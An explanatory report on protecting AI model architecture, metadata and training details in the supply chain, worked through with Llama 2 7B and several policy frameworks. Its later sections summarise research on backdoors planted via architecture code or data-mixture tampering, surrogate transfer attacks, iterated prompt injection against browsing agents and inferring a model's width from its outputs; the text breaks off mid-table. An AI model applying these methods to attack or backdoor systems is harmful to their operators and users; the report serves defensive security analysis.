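# Model architecture, metadata and training details as protected assets in the AI supply chain

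## The parts of an AI model and the organisations they pass between

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Building and running one usually takes several organisations. One supplies data, another trains the model, and others rent out computers, distribute the finished files or build products on them. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, defines the AI supply chain as the organisations, people, activities, information and resources behind the research, development and deployment of AI.

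Information about the model travels along the chain with it. This includes the architecture (the model's design), the details of how the developer trained it, and metadata, which is data about the model such as configuration files and version records. Developers often treat this information as an asset, meaning something whose exposure, alteration or loss would harm its holder or those who depend on it. But security agencies and regulators ask developers to disclose much of the same information, so that an organisation running a model can find out what it contains and where it came from. The conflict between protection and disclosure varies by item. It is smaller for a file that every customer needs to run the model than for the list of websites behind its training data.

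Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example. Newer models outperform it, but Meta published both the model and a detailed paper about it (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*), so outsiders can inspect most of the items discussed here.

### Architecture and weights

The architecture of a model is its layers, their sizes and the way data flows through them. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers the model learns. The weights determine how the network processes its input, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A working model needs both the architecture and the weights. Sherman gives the example of a scientist who downloads one architecture, duplicates it and trains each copy on different data. The two resulting models share a design but behave very differently.

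Llama 2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, passes the rows through a stack of layers and ends with a score for every possible next token. A small text file called config.json holds the dimensions. A user of Nvidia's developer forum quoted the whole file in a post titled *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, and these are the entries that matter most:

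| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_hidden_layers | 32 | Number of layers |
| hidden_size | 4096 | Width: how many numbers represent one token between layers |
| intermediate_size | 11008 | Inner width: how many numbers represent it in the middle of a layer |
| vocab_size | 32000 | Number of different tokens |
| num_attention_heads, num_key_value_heads | 32, 32 | How each layer divides up the work of relating tokens to one another |
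| tie_word_embeddings | false | The input and output token tables are separate |
| torch_dtype | float16 | Each weight takes two bytes |

Anyone who has these few entries can work out the size of the model. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block, where information moves between tokens, uses four square grids of weights, each as wide and as tall as the width of the model. That gives 4 × 4096², or about 67.1 million weights. The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, uses three grids that connect the width to the inner width: 3 × 4096 × 11008, or about 135.3 million. (Many older transformers have two grids there. Meta chose a function called SwiGLU, which needs a third.) One layer therefore holds about 202.4 million weights, and 32 layers hold about 6.48 billion. The two token tables, one at the entrance and one at the exit, add 2 × 32,000 × 4096, or about 262 million.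 In full:

layers × (4 × width² + 3 × width × inner width) + 2 × vocabulary × width = 6,738,149,376

The sum omits about 266,000 scaling weights, roughly 0.004% of the total. The term 4 × width² is correct only when the two "heads" entries are equal. In the 34- and 70-billion-weight versions, groups of attention heads share some of their weights, a technique called grouped-query attention, so the term would be too high.

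The model's 6.74 billion weights take up about 13.48 gigabytes at two bytes each. In *Llama-2-7b-hf*, NousResearch's copy of the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, the two main weight files match this total, at 9.98 and 3.5 gigabytes. Three files in an older format total 26.95 gigabytes, consistent with four bytes per weight. The configuration file in the same folder, which describes the model's design, is 583 bytes, so the weights are about 23 million times larger. A company that monitors its network for unusually large transfers may therefore catch someone copying the weights, but the configuration file is too small to stand out.

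The file describes nearly all of the architecture, but the order of operations inside a layer is in a piece of public software, which the file refers to by the name LlamaForCausalLM. The file also does not distinguish between Llama 2 models of the same size. A copy of the chat version's configuration, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, contains the same dimensions as the base model's. The chat model holds a conversation, while the base model merely continues a text, because training gave them different weights.

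### Training details

Training details cover the data and its mixture, the settings, the methods, the order of the stages and the computing power. The configuration file contains almost none of this, but Touvron and colleagues report much of it. Meta first trained the base model to predict the next token on 2 trillion tokens of text, in batches of 4 million, or about 500,000 updates of the weights. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then declined to a tenth of that. For the 7B model, this stage took 184,320 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to 21 years on a single chip.

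To make the chat version, Meta fine-tuned the model on 27,540 example conversations, then collected more than 1.4 million human judgements about which of two answers was better. It used these judgements to train separate scoring models, which guided several more rounds of tuning. In one of the methods, the 70B model produced many answers to each prompt and a scoring model picked the best. Meta then trained the smaller chat models on the 70B model's answers. This is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

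The paper gives much less detail about the base model's data. Touvron and colleagues describe it as a new mix of publicly available sources that excludes data from Meta's own products. They say Meta tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources, but they name no sources and give no proportions in that description. Meta kept these details to itself even though it published the model's weights, architecture and learning rate, which gives some indication of which training details a company considers worth guarding.

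### Metadata, model cards and AIBOMs

Metadata is a loose word, and it helps to divide it into configuration, documentation, lineage and logs, because different things go wrong with each.

Configuration is metadata that software reads. When a program loads Llama 2, it builds the network according to config.json, so a wrong entry can change how the model runs or stop it from running. This metadata also describes the architecture, so anyone who obtains the file has most of the design.

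The documentation is written for people and usually takes the form of a model card, a short document that describes a model, who made it and how, its intended use and its limits. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal, which Hugging Face later adopted for the models on its site. Llama 2's card is a single table that includes the training dates (January to July 2023), the intended use (commercial and research work in English) and the cutoff date for the base model's data (September 2022). A false model card does not change the model, but it can lead a buyer to use the model for something it does badly.

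Lineage is the record of which earlier models and datasets a model derives from. It matters when someone discovers a flaw in an ancestor, because every owner of a descendant needs to know. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call lineage critical for tracing inherited problems, but hard to document after extensive retraining or the merging of several models. The 7B chat model's ancestors, for example, include the 7B base model and, through distillation, the 70B chat model, but only a reader of the paper would learn about the 70B model.

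A model's files can also reveal its lineage by accident. One research group's copy of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face has a configuration file whose first entry is a storage path on the group's server. The path includes the name of the intermediate copy the group started from. The same file gives the longest text the model can handle as 2,048 tokens, half of what Touvron and colleagues report. Nothing suggests malice, and an outdated upstream file is the likelier cause, but a user who trusted the entry would still limit the model to shorter texts than it can handle.

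Logs are records of a model's training and use, such as error rates, performance figures and, once the model is deployed, often users' questions. Meta chose to publish a small part of its training log, a chart of the falling error rate. Logs from a deployed model are more sensitive because they may contain private text, and leaking that text harms people who had no part in making the model.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, collects much of this information in one inventory. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in an ordinary program. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a body of government cybersecurity agencies, calls it an "SBOM for AI" and defines it as a structured record of an AI system's components and their supply chain relationships. Besides software and datasets, the G7 list has entries for a model's architecture, number of parameters,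 training techniques and lineage, and for a hash, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, stress that the inventory should be machine-readable. A company could then search thousands of systems for one faulty component, which it could hardly do with model cards in free prose.

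The vocabulary in this area has not settled. The G7 document uses "metadata" for a group of entries about the inventory itself, such as who compiled it and with which tool. Friedman and Leiserson say there is still no broad agreement on which entries an AIBOM must have. They also point out that an AIBOM shows what went into a system but cannot fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment, so an investigator would need the logs to establish that.

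### Confidentiality and integrity

New Zealand's NCSC (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance with the cybersecurity agencies of several other countries, that a weakness in any component of the supply chain can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, and integrity means keeping it from being wrongly altered.

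An item can need confidentiality, integrity or both. Llama 2's architecture has been public since 2023, so it no longer needs confidentiality, but everyone who downloads config.json depends on its integrity. The data mixture needs both. Hashes help only with integrity, and only partly. The NCSC notes that a matching hash shows that a file is the one its source published, but not whether someone changed it before publication. A hash of the weight files also doesn't cover the configuration file stored with them.

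### Who receives what

The chain for Llama 2 began with the vendors that supplied human annotators. The annotators wrote prompts and picked the better of two answers from different versions of a model still in development. They needed to see Meta's guidelines and the model's output, but not its weights or configuration. Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

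Meta, as the developer, held everything. It trained the base models on its own computers, but the model card shows that fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation also ran on rented cloud machines. A machine that fine-tunes a model has to load the weights, the configuration and the training examples, so all of these were on another company's hardware before the release. Cloud companies can also be distributors. Microsoft offers the finished model, with the text of its card, on the Azure catalogue page *Llama 2 7b*. Sherman observes that such double roles are common and gives the example of Amazon Web Services, which hosts public training datasets and rents out the machines on which customers train.

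The model then passed to a model repository. The NousResearch folder on Hugging Face contains the weights, the configuration, the files used to split text into tokens, the licence, a use policy and a readme, but no training data. From there the model reached downstream providers, companies that build their own products on another company's model. Hugging Face's *Llama 2 (7B)*, the page for a version made for AMD's chips, lists Meta's model as its base and states that users must accept Meta's licence before downloading the weights. Downstream providers then add their own metadata, including new lineage entries and logs of their users' queries.

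Auditors and regulators are at the end of the chain and depend on what others give them. Sherman writes that some companies let purchasers audit parts of their data supply chain, but typically not all of the training data or every weight. Regulators receive what the law entitles them to. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation on architecture, training methods and data for certain systems.

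| | Architecture and configuration | Weights | Training details | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | No | No, only sample outputs | Guidelines and its own annotations | Of its own work |
| Developer (Meta) | Yes | Yes | All | Of training |
| Cloud host for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning data and settings | Of the jobs it runs |
| Model repository | Yes | Yes | The published part | Of downloads |
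| Downstream provider | Yes | Yes | The published part | Of its users' queries |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | The published part, plus what the developer agrees to show | By agreement |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | The published part, plus what the law requires | Where the law provides for it |

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the lower half of the table is very different. There is no public repository, and downstream providers send their queries through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program uses another, and get back answers but no files. They know only what the developer chooses to tell them about the architecture and training. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The corresponding AIBOM entries will therefore often be empty for the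 most widely used models. The memo recommends keeping the entries and marking each gap as a "known unknown", so that customers can see what the supplier has left out.

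## How supply chain analyses classify architecture, metadata and training details

Several governments, standards bodies and researchers have listed what an organisation should protect in its AI supply chain. These lists matter because a security team usually begins with an inventory and sets rules for each kind of item in it. If a model's configuration file isn't listed, there may be no one responsible for checking it. Most of the lists include training data and weights, but they treat architecture, training details and metadata much less consistently. Where these do appear, the concern is generally more about tampering and poor records than about theft.

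### Sherman's seven data components

Sherman divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components. Llama 2 has something under each heading:

| Component | Meaning | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Datasets that shape the model | 2 trillion tokens of text, plus example conversations and human judgements |
| Testing data | Datasets for measuring how well the model performs | Benchmark questions |
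| Models | The whole program, made up of architecture and weights | The complete download |
| Model architectures | The layout of the model | config.json and the public software it refers to |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | 6.74 billion numbers |
| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | Systems through which other programs send data to a model and get data back | A cloud service that answers queries with Llama 2 |
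| Software development kits (SDKs) | Ready-made code that developers add to their own programs | Code that connects a phone app to such a service |

Sherman defines architecture as "the layout of how data flows and processes within an AI model", including its inputs, hidden layers and outputs. The definition does not include the sizes of the layers, so under its wording the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 could count as one architecture, although the larger version has more and wider layers.

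Sherman's two examples are also broad. One is ResNet, a 2015 design for image recognition that adds the output of one layer to the output of a later one. The other is the encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network turns the input into numbers and another generates the output from them. Both are families of designs that researchers published years ago, so nobody could steal them. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret is usually protecting something more specific, such as the number of layers in a particular model or an unpublished change to the attention block.

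The list is meant to correct what Sherman calls a swinging pendulum in American policy. Around 2017 and 2018, many people in Washington believed data was "the new oil" and that the country with the most training data would lead in AI. Attention later moved to model weights, and the Biden administration wrote export rules that covered some of them. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model, American AI companies lost about $1 trillion in market value within a day. Sherman links the fall to fears that other companies could easily copy DeepSeek's use of open weights.

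According to Sherman, when the quantity of data was the main concern, lobbyists and policy papers argued for weak privacy laws so that the United States could compete with China. This focus on data left model weights less protected, because rules on privacy and data security also help keep intruders away from them. Sherman adds that people who treat each component as new tend to overlook ordinary security practices, such as encryption and access controls, that would already protect it.

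The point about cost is persuasive, but the history behind it is less well supported. Sherman bases it on a selection of interviews, articles and lobbying statements, and some of the people cited rejected the focus on quantity at the time. Matt Sheehan, for example, argued in 2019 for the think tank MacroPolo that the depth, quality, diversity and accessibility of data matter as well. Sherman also leaves computing power for a separate report, while acknowledging that policymakers spent a lot of time on it. If the history included computing power, it might show policymakers adding new concerns over time rather than swinging between them.

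### What the seven components leave out

The seven components do not include training details. Sherman took some inspiration from a 2024 paper on the supply chain of large language models by Qiang Hu and three other researchers, but chose to list the data components rather than the activities that produce them, and a training recipe describes an activity. The 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 are therefore a component, but the proportions in which Meta mixed its sources, the learning rate and the order of the training stages are not. Computing power, another training detail, appears in an example under weights (closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), but only to help identify which weights matter.

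The absence of metadata is harder to explain, because Sherman's description of the subject includes data describing a model's "properties and behavior", which is a fair description of a model card. The introduction also lists users' uploads, the model's answers and the performance figures in a system log as data components. None of these is among the seven. Sherman mentions an AIBOM once, as a document that a customer could request from a supplier, but does not discuss what would happen if it were false or if an unauthorized person obtained it.

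APIs and SDKs raise the opposite problem. Sherman says they are "neither data nor models themselves" but includes them because they are widespread and so much data passes through them. Sherman then has to leave them out of the part of the brief on data in storage, in transit and in use, which applies to only five of the seven components. The reason for including them is sensible, but it would equally justify including configuration files, since everyone who runs Llama 2 loads config.json.

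The components also overlap, since one of the five that are data, the model, is the sum of two others. Sherman accepts that the components overlap and depend on one another, and one could arguably class config.json under architecture and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) under models. The model card, the licence and the lineage record still don't clearly fit under any component. For simplicity, Sherman also excludes AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. This leaves out a good deal of configuration, because an agent's instructions and permissions largely determine what it does.

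In the running text, the only risk Sherman describes specifically for architecture is tampering. An attacker could alter the design to insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The worked examples of theft concern other components. In one, a spying firm wants a university's health training data, and in the other, a military hacker wants a start-up's image recognition weights. The recommendations likewise refer to "theft" of weights and "manipulation" of training data and architecture.

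Some of the general passages could apply to a stolen architecture. Sherman mentions the theft of trade secrets, and also the theft of data to understand a model's behaviour and then attack it. A copy of the design might help with this. But Sherman never connects these risks to architecture, so the brief is good evidence that architecture needs protection from alteration but only weak evidence that it needs to be secret.

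### How other classifications compare

Other organisations use different classifications. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners, who together represent eight countries, use five classes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) has four, called dimensions. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles, one of which is about assets. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with almost the same wording. The oldest of these documents is a taxonomy that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in December 2020.

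| Source | Main classes | Architecture | Training details | Metadata | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman | Seven data components | A component | Not named | Only in passing | Theft of data and weights, tampering with data and architecture |
| New Zealand's NCSC | Data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, third-party services | Only in the definition of a model | Data sources, as something buyers should look for | A hiding place for malware; AIBOMs recommended | Tampering |
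| Coalition for Secure AI | Data, model, application, infrastructure | Named, as part of the model | Data mixture and training settings named | Origin records named | Tampering, and missing or false records |
| UK government and ETSI | 13 principles, no list of asset classes | Not named | Data sources, as something to document | Hashes and logs of configuration changes | Unauthorised access to data and weights, poor records |
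| ENISA | Data, model, actors, processes, environment and tools, artefacts | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own | Deliberate or accidental damage of any kind |

The eight-nation guidance emphasizes integrity most clearly. It describes seven risks to data and models: low-quality data, poisoned data, exposure of training data, malicious code in saved model files, poisoned models, malware hidden inside a model, and inputs designed to fool a model. Only the exposure of training data is a risk to confidentiality. The seven risks do not include the theft of a model, its design or its training method.

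New Zealand's NCSC and its partners wrote the guidance for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems, and gave each risk a "key question" that a buyer can ask a vendor. A company that buys a model loses little if the design leaks, but it could lose a great deal if the files contain malware. The guidance therefore treats information about a model mainly as a safeguard. It advises buyers to look for models whose suppliers are open about training data sources, safety evaluations and bias testing. Buyers can also use diagrams of a model's structure to help understand it, which makes poisoning easier to spot.

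Under the same guidance, organisations should require an AIBOM because metadata can help buyers. But metadata can also carry an attack, since antivirus software may not check a model's metadata for pieces of malicious code. A company that follows the guidance would therefore want more metadata from its suppliers and have to inspect it more carefully.

The Coalition for Secure AI covers architecture and training details in much more depth. In describing model training, it treats architecture code as a component to protect, alongside the training data and the software framework. The code sets the layers, the activation functions (the formulas each layer applies to its numbers) and the attention heads. The coalition groups this code with hyperparameters, which are settings people choose rather than numbers the model learns. Someone could add a backdoor by altering the code, or produce a model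 with particular weaknesses by altering the hyperparameters.

The coalition's example of a data mixture shows why training details need an entry separate from training data. In the example, a developer draws 80% of its training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. If an intruder changed these settings to 60%, 15% and 25%, then in a training run as long as Llama 2's, the model would train on 500 billion tokens from forums instead of 100 billion. The intruder would not have edited any documents, so a hash of every data file would still match. A company that protected only the data would miss the change, which is why the coalition wants developers to record the mixture cryptographically.

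This scheme also treats records of origin as an asset in their own right. The coalition lists "lack of model provenance or incorrect provenance" as a separate threat. Records may be incomplete or missing, or an attacker may have changed them to conceal something else. A bad model could then go into service unnoticed, and investigators would take longer to work out what had happened. The coalition also complains that three well-known frameworks, from Google, Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, concentrate on attacks against finished models and pay too little attention to where models come from.

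The evidence for these worries is uneven. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners cite real cases of malicious files, including harmful models on a popular sharing platform and a compromised AI software library that installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on users' machines in 2024. They also cite reports that attackers are already poisoning training data. They say an intruder could manipulate a data mixture, but cite no recorded case. The attack is plausible for someone with access to the training system, but how often it happens is unknown.

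Under the British code's principle on assets, the UK government instead asks organisations to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how they depend on one another, and to track and secure everything in it. The government doesn't list what belongs in the inventory. Neither does ETSI, whose glossary defines basic terms such as "training" and "prompt" but not "asset". The principle's examples are training data, test data and weights, and developers must put proportionate protections in place where "training data or model weights could be confidential". Sherman accuses American policymakers of swinging between training data and weights, so this narrow focus is not limited to the United States.

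Other parts of the code cover some of what is missing, either as requirements ("shall") or as recommendations ("should"). Developers shall document where they got public training data and shall release hashes for the model components they share. They should log changes to system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question) and other configuration, and should check that a model's outputs don't allow users to reverse engineer its "non-public aspects". Those aspects presumably include a secret architecture, which would then be covered only by a recommendation that doesn't name it, while confidential weights have an explicit requirement.

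ETSI also requires organisations that retire a model to securely delete its configuration details and the relevant data. The requirement is sensible, but it would be easier to follow if the principle on inventories listed configuration as an example, because an organisation can only delete copies it knows about.

These details matter more now that the code has become a European standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on earlier British and American guidelines for secure AI development. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards.

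Official material accompanying the British code is more explicit about theft. The government commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect. The guide lists model theft as a threat, along with model extraction, in which an attacker recreates a model by studying its answers to many queries. According to the glossary, extraction could expose trade secrets. The glossary also defines a bill of materials for machine learning that covers parameters and training configurations, so an organisation using this definition would have training details in its inventory after all.

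British advice on openness is mixed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was one of the agencies behind the eight-nation guidance, which advises looking for transparent suppliers, but the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* includes a principle called "Minimise an adversary's knowledge". A developer could try to follow both by telling customers more than it tells the public, although this only works if customers can keep the extra information confidential.

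ENISA's taxonomy predates the wide use of chatbots. ENISA identified the most relevant assets at each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to maintaining the finished model, and sorted them into six categories, which include people and processes as well as files. This scheme suits training details better than Sherman's in one respect, because a training method is hard to place in a list of data but could reasonably go under processes. ENISA expected the mapping of AI assets to take time to mature, and the differences between the later lists suggest that it was right.

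### What makes an item an asset

Much of the disagreement arises because the analyses address different people's concerns. Developers worry that a rival will copy their model, while customers worry that someone has tampered with the model or that its documentation is wrong. A usable definition of an asset has to cover both sets of concerns.

ENISA defines an asset as anything that has value to an individual or organisation "and therefore requires protection", but value alone does not show that an item needs protection. Llama 2's architecture, for example, is valuable, but keeping it secret would protect nobody. It is more useful to consider exposure, alteration and loss separately, and to identify who each would harm, whether the organisation that holds the item or others who depend on it.

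The value of keeping an asset secret depends on who holds it and what is already public. Sherman imagines a start-up with no revenue yet, whose executives believe that a competitor with a copy of its weights could put it out of business. A thief who copied the Llama 2 weights from Meta would have gained only what was already available as a free download. The value of secrecy can also change over time. A design may be worth hiding while a model is in development, but hiding it has no value once the company publishes it.

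Almost every file passes such a broad test, so the inventory will be long, but it can still be useful because most items pass on only one count. Nearly anything that software loads needs protection from alteration, and an organisation can provide much of that with little effort by keeping hashes of all the files in a folder. Far fewer items need secrecy, which is harder to provide because it means restricting who can work with them. Asking about each harm separately lets the organisation reserve the more demanding measures for the items that need them. Four items that the usual lists tend to overlook illustrate the test.

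The tokenizer is an asset mainly because changing it can corrupt the model's input. It assigns each token a number, from 0 to 31,999 in Llama 2, which the model uses to find the token's row in its embedding table. If an attacker swapped the numbers for "not" and "now", the model would process each word as the other. The weights and config.json would be unchanged, as would their hashes. Losing the tokenizer would also be serious, since the weights are of little use without a way to convert text into the right numbers.

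Exposure of a tokenizer is a smaller concern, but it can matter. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text, so the vocabulary contains clues to the languages and subjects in that sample. This hardly matters for Llama 2, whose tokenizer is public, but a company that keeps its data mixture secret has more reason to be careful about publishing its tokenizer.

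A system prompt is also most sensitive to alteration. Editing one sentence can change the answers every user receives without changing the model's files. The UK government and ETSI therefore recommend an audit log of changes, which developers may share with the organisations and people who use the model. Sotiropoulos, however, counts disclosure of "system configuration details" as a threat.

Which view is right depends on what the prompt contains. A small shop might run a chatbot to help customers with products and orders. If the prompt contains only instructions to be polite and explain the returns policy, the shop loses nothing when a customer reads it. But if it includes the largest discount the chatbot may offer, customers who read it will ask for that discount. The shop can avoid most of this problem by keeping such facts out of the prompt and enforcing the limit with ordinary software,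 though it still needs to know who changed the prompt and when.

The training loss curve, the chart of falling error that Meta published for Llama 2, is a weaker candidate for protection. Nobody can rebuild a model from it. If a model is unreleased, a rival could use a curve plotted against the number of training tokens to judge how efficiently the developer was training, but this is much less valuable than knowing the training method. Altering the chart would not alter the model, because running the model does not require the chart.

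The training loss curve is mainly useful as evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who changes a recent checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and then forces training to restart from it. A crude change might appear as a sudden jump in the curve at the restart, but a subtle backdoor might leave no trace because it would barely affect the average error. The developer therefore has some reason to keep the original log and prevent staff from editing it, at least for as long as it might need to investigate. Customers have little stake in the curve unless they are relying on the developer to investigate.

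A list of data suppliers meets every part of the test. A competitor could use it to decide whom to approach, which can be valuable given how much Llama 2's performance varied with the annotation vendor. The list would also tell an attacker which suppliers to compromise. According to New Zealand's NCSC and its partners, poisoned data is hard to detect, especially when it was poisoned at the source, so a supplier with weak security would be an attractive target.

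False or missing entries in a training data record mostly harm people other than the developer. The UK government recommends that developers record at least the source of their training data, such as a web address, and the date and time they obtained it. If someone later reports that a site contained poisoned text during a certain week, the developer can check whether it collected pages from the site at that time. If the record has a gap, neither the developer nor any company that built a product on the model can tell. Sherman therefore advises customers to ask AI developers about the sources of their data, but concedes that this may be difficult. The developer has good reasons to keep the record private, but its customers need it to be accurate and need some way to find out what is in it.

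## Whether hiding the architecture protects a deployed model

Developers who keep a model's design secret often give security as a reason. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for leaving details of GPT-4's architecture and size out of its 2023 report on the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) interpret the safety reason to be that a model is easier to attack when outsiders know more about it. The NCSC's advice to minimise an adversary's knowledge follows similar reasoning.

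The argument concerns a model whose weights are private and which customers reach only through an API. Secrecy also has commercial value, but the security argument depends on three premises of its own:

1. Knowing the architecture makes a model easier to attack.
2. Attackers have no other way to learn the architecture.
3. Hiding the architecture costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

Most of these attacks are inputs that make a model produce wrong or unsafe output, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

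### How much the architecture helps an attacker

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on a secret design. In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is practical because many people build and use a cipher, so its design tends to leak. Replacing a design is also slow, while making a new key takes moments.

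By this standard, a developer should make a model secure on the assumption that attackers know its architecture. But while a good cipher stays secure after its design is published, neural networks generally can't withstand an attacker who has the whole model. The weights are the closest thing a model has to a key, but attackers often don't need them. They find or train a similar model, called a surrogate, work out an input that fools it, and try the same input on the target. If the architecture matters to the attack, these inputs should work better when the surrogate and the target have the same architecture.

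*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tests this idea on 60 programs that detect faces generated or altered with AI. The researchers trained one detector for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. For each detector, they slightly altered 2,000 fake images so that it would accept them as authentic, then showed the altered images to the other 59.

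The first attack method, AutoAttack, succeeded 99.78% of the time on the detector it was aimed at, but only 7.21% of the time on the others. The second, CW-EOT, looks for alterations that still work after small rotations and other changes to the image. It succeeded 99.96% of the time on the detector it was aimed at and 19.52% on the others. The next table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and the target had something in common.

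| What they shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Broad family of architectures | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

Sharing an architecture clearly helped, but AutoAttack still averaged only 21% to 32% between detectors with the same architecture, so most of the advantage of having the whole model came from the weights. With CW-EOT, pretraining and training data mattered more than the architecture. A developer who hid the architecture but disclosed how it had pretrained the detector would give an attacker using CW-EOT the more useful information. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

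In another study, knowing a classifier's architecture helped an attacker nearly as much as having its weights. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a system that disguises internet traffic so that a censor's classifier does not recognise it. The system succeeded about 89% to 94% of the time against the exact classifier used to develop the disguise. Its success rate fell by 5.8% to 14.4% against a separately trained classifier of the same architecture. But a good surrogate, the classifier on which the disguise is developed, could partly make up for not knowing the architecture. Disguises developed on the more powerful of two surrogates worked better against a range of other designs.

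An attacker may gain more from knowing which model the target descends from than from knowing its architecture. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports attacks on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its test tasks normally and 48.98% with a random patch added to its view. Patches developed on its direct ancestor reduced the completion rate to between 33.2% and 41.4%. Patches from a model that shared only the language part of OpenVLA's design reduced it to about 44%, and those from an unrelated model had about the same effect as the random patch.

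The ancestor passed on its learned weights as well as its architecture, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that jailbreaks generally work better on a company's model when the attacker knows which public model the company fine-tuned.

Some attacks lose little when the architecture changes. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attack developed on one driving model worked about as well on another as it did when the attacker knew the target's weights. The two architectures differed, but both used the same type of network to process images, which may explain the result.

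*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) studies text that moves an item up a list ranked by a language model. Text developed on the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave the item an average position of 3.37 on that model and did almost as well on three other open models. It was less effective on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1, where the average position was 5.76. GPT-5.1 is also much larger, so secrecy may not be the reason.

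Many attackers can skip the surrogate and repeatedly try attacks on the deployed model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that browse the web against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web content. The original instructions worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the instructions along the way, the rate rose to 30.66% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% for the other five. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are closed models, so the attacker reached their rates without the models' weights or configuration files.

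*SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks on language models, also suggests that keeping a model closed offers limited protection. Under attacks that use only a model's answers, closed and open models gave newly harmful answers at nearly the same rate, 20.4% and 21.2%. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

For prompt injection attacks, a model's name may be more useful to an attacker than its number of layers. According to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), including the correct names of the model and the user raised an attack's success by 4.1%, while wrong names slightly lowered it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) argues that an attacker who recognises a model can choose attacks that already work on it, and that a website could recognise an agent's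 model from its actions on the page.

### How a model's outputs reveal its width

Even where knowing the architecture helps attackers, hiding it is useful only if they cannot work it out themselves. In 2024 two research groups showed that they could learn a commercial model's width, one part of its architecture, from its outputs.

A language model computes its token scores by multiplying a final row of numbers, called the hidden vector, by the output token table. In Llama 2 7B, this turns a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. Because so few numbers determine so many scores, the scores follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

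Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. Prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The model scores a word by multiplying each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in the word's row and adding the results. The row for "the" is (1, 2), so its score after prompt A is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

| Word | Row in the output table | Score after prompt A | Score after prompt B | Score after prompt C |
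|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
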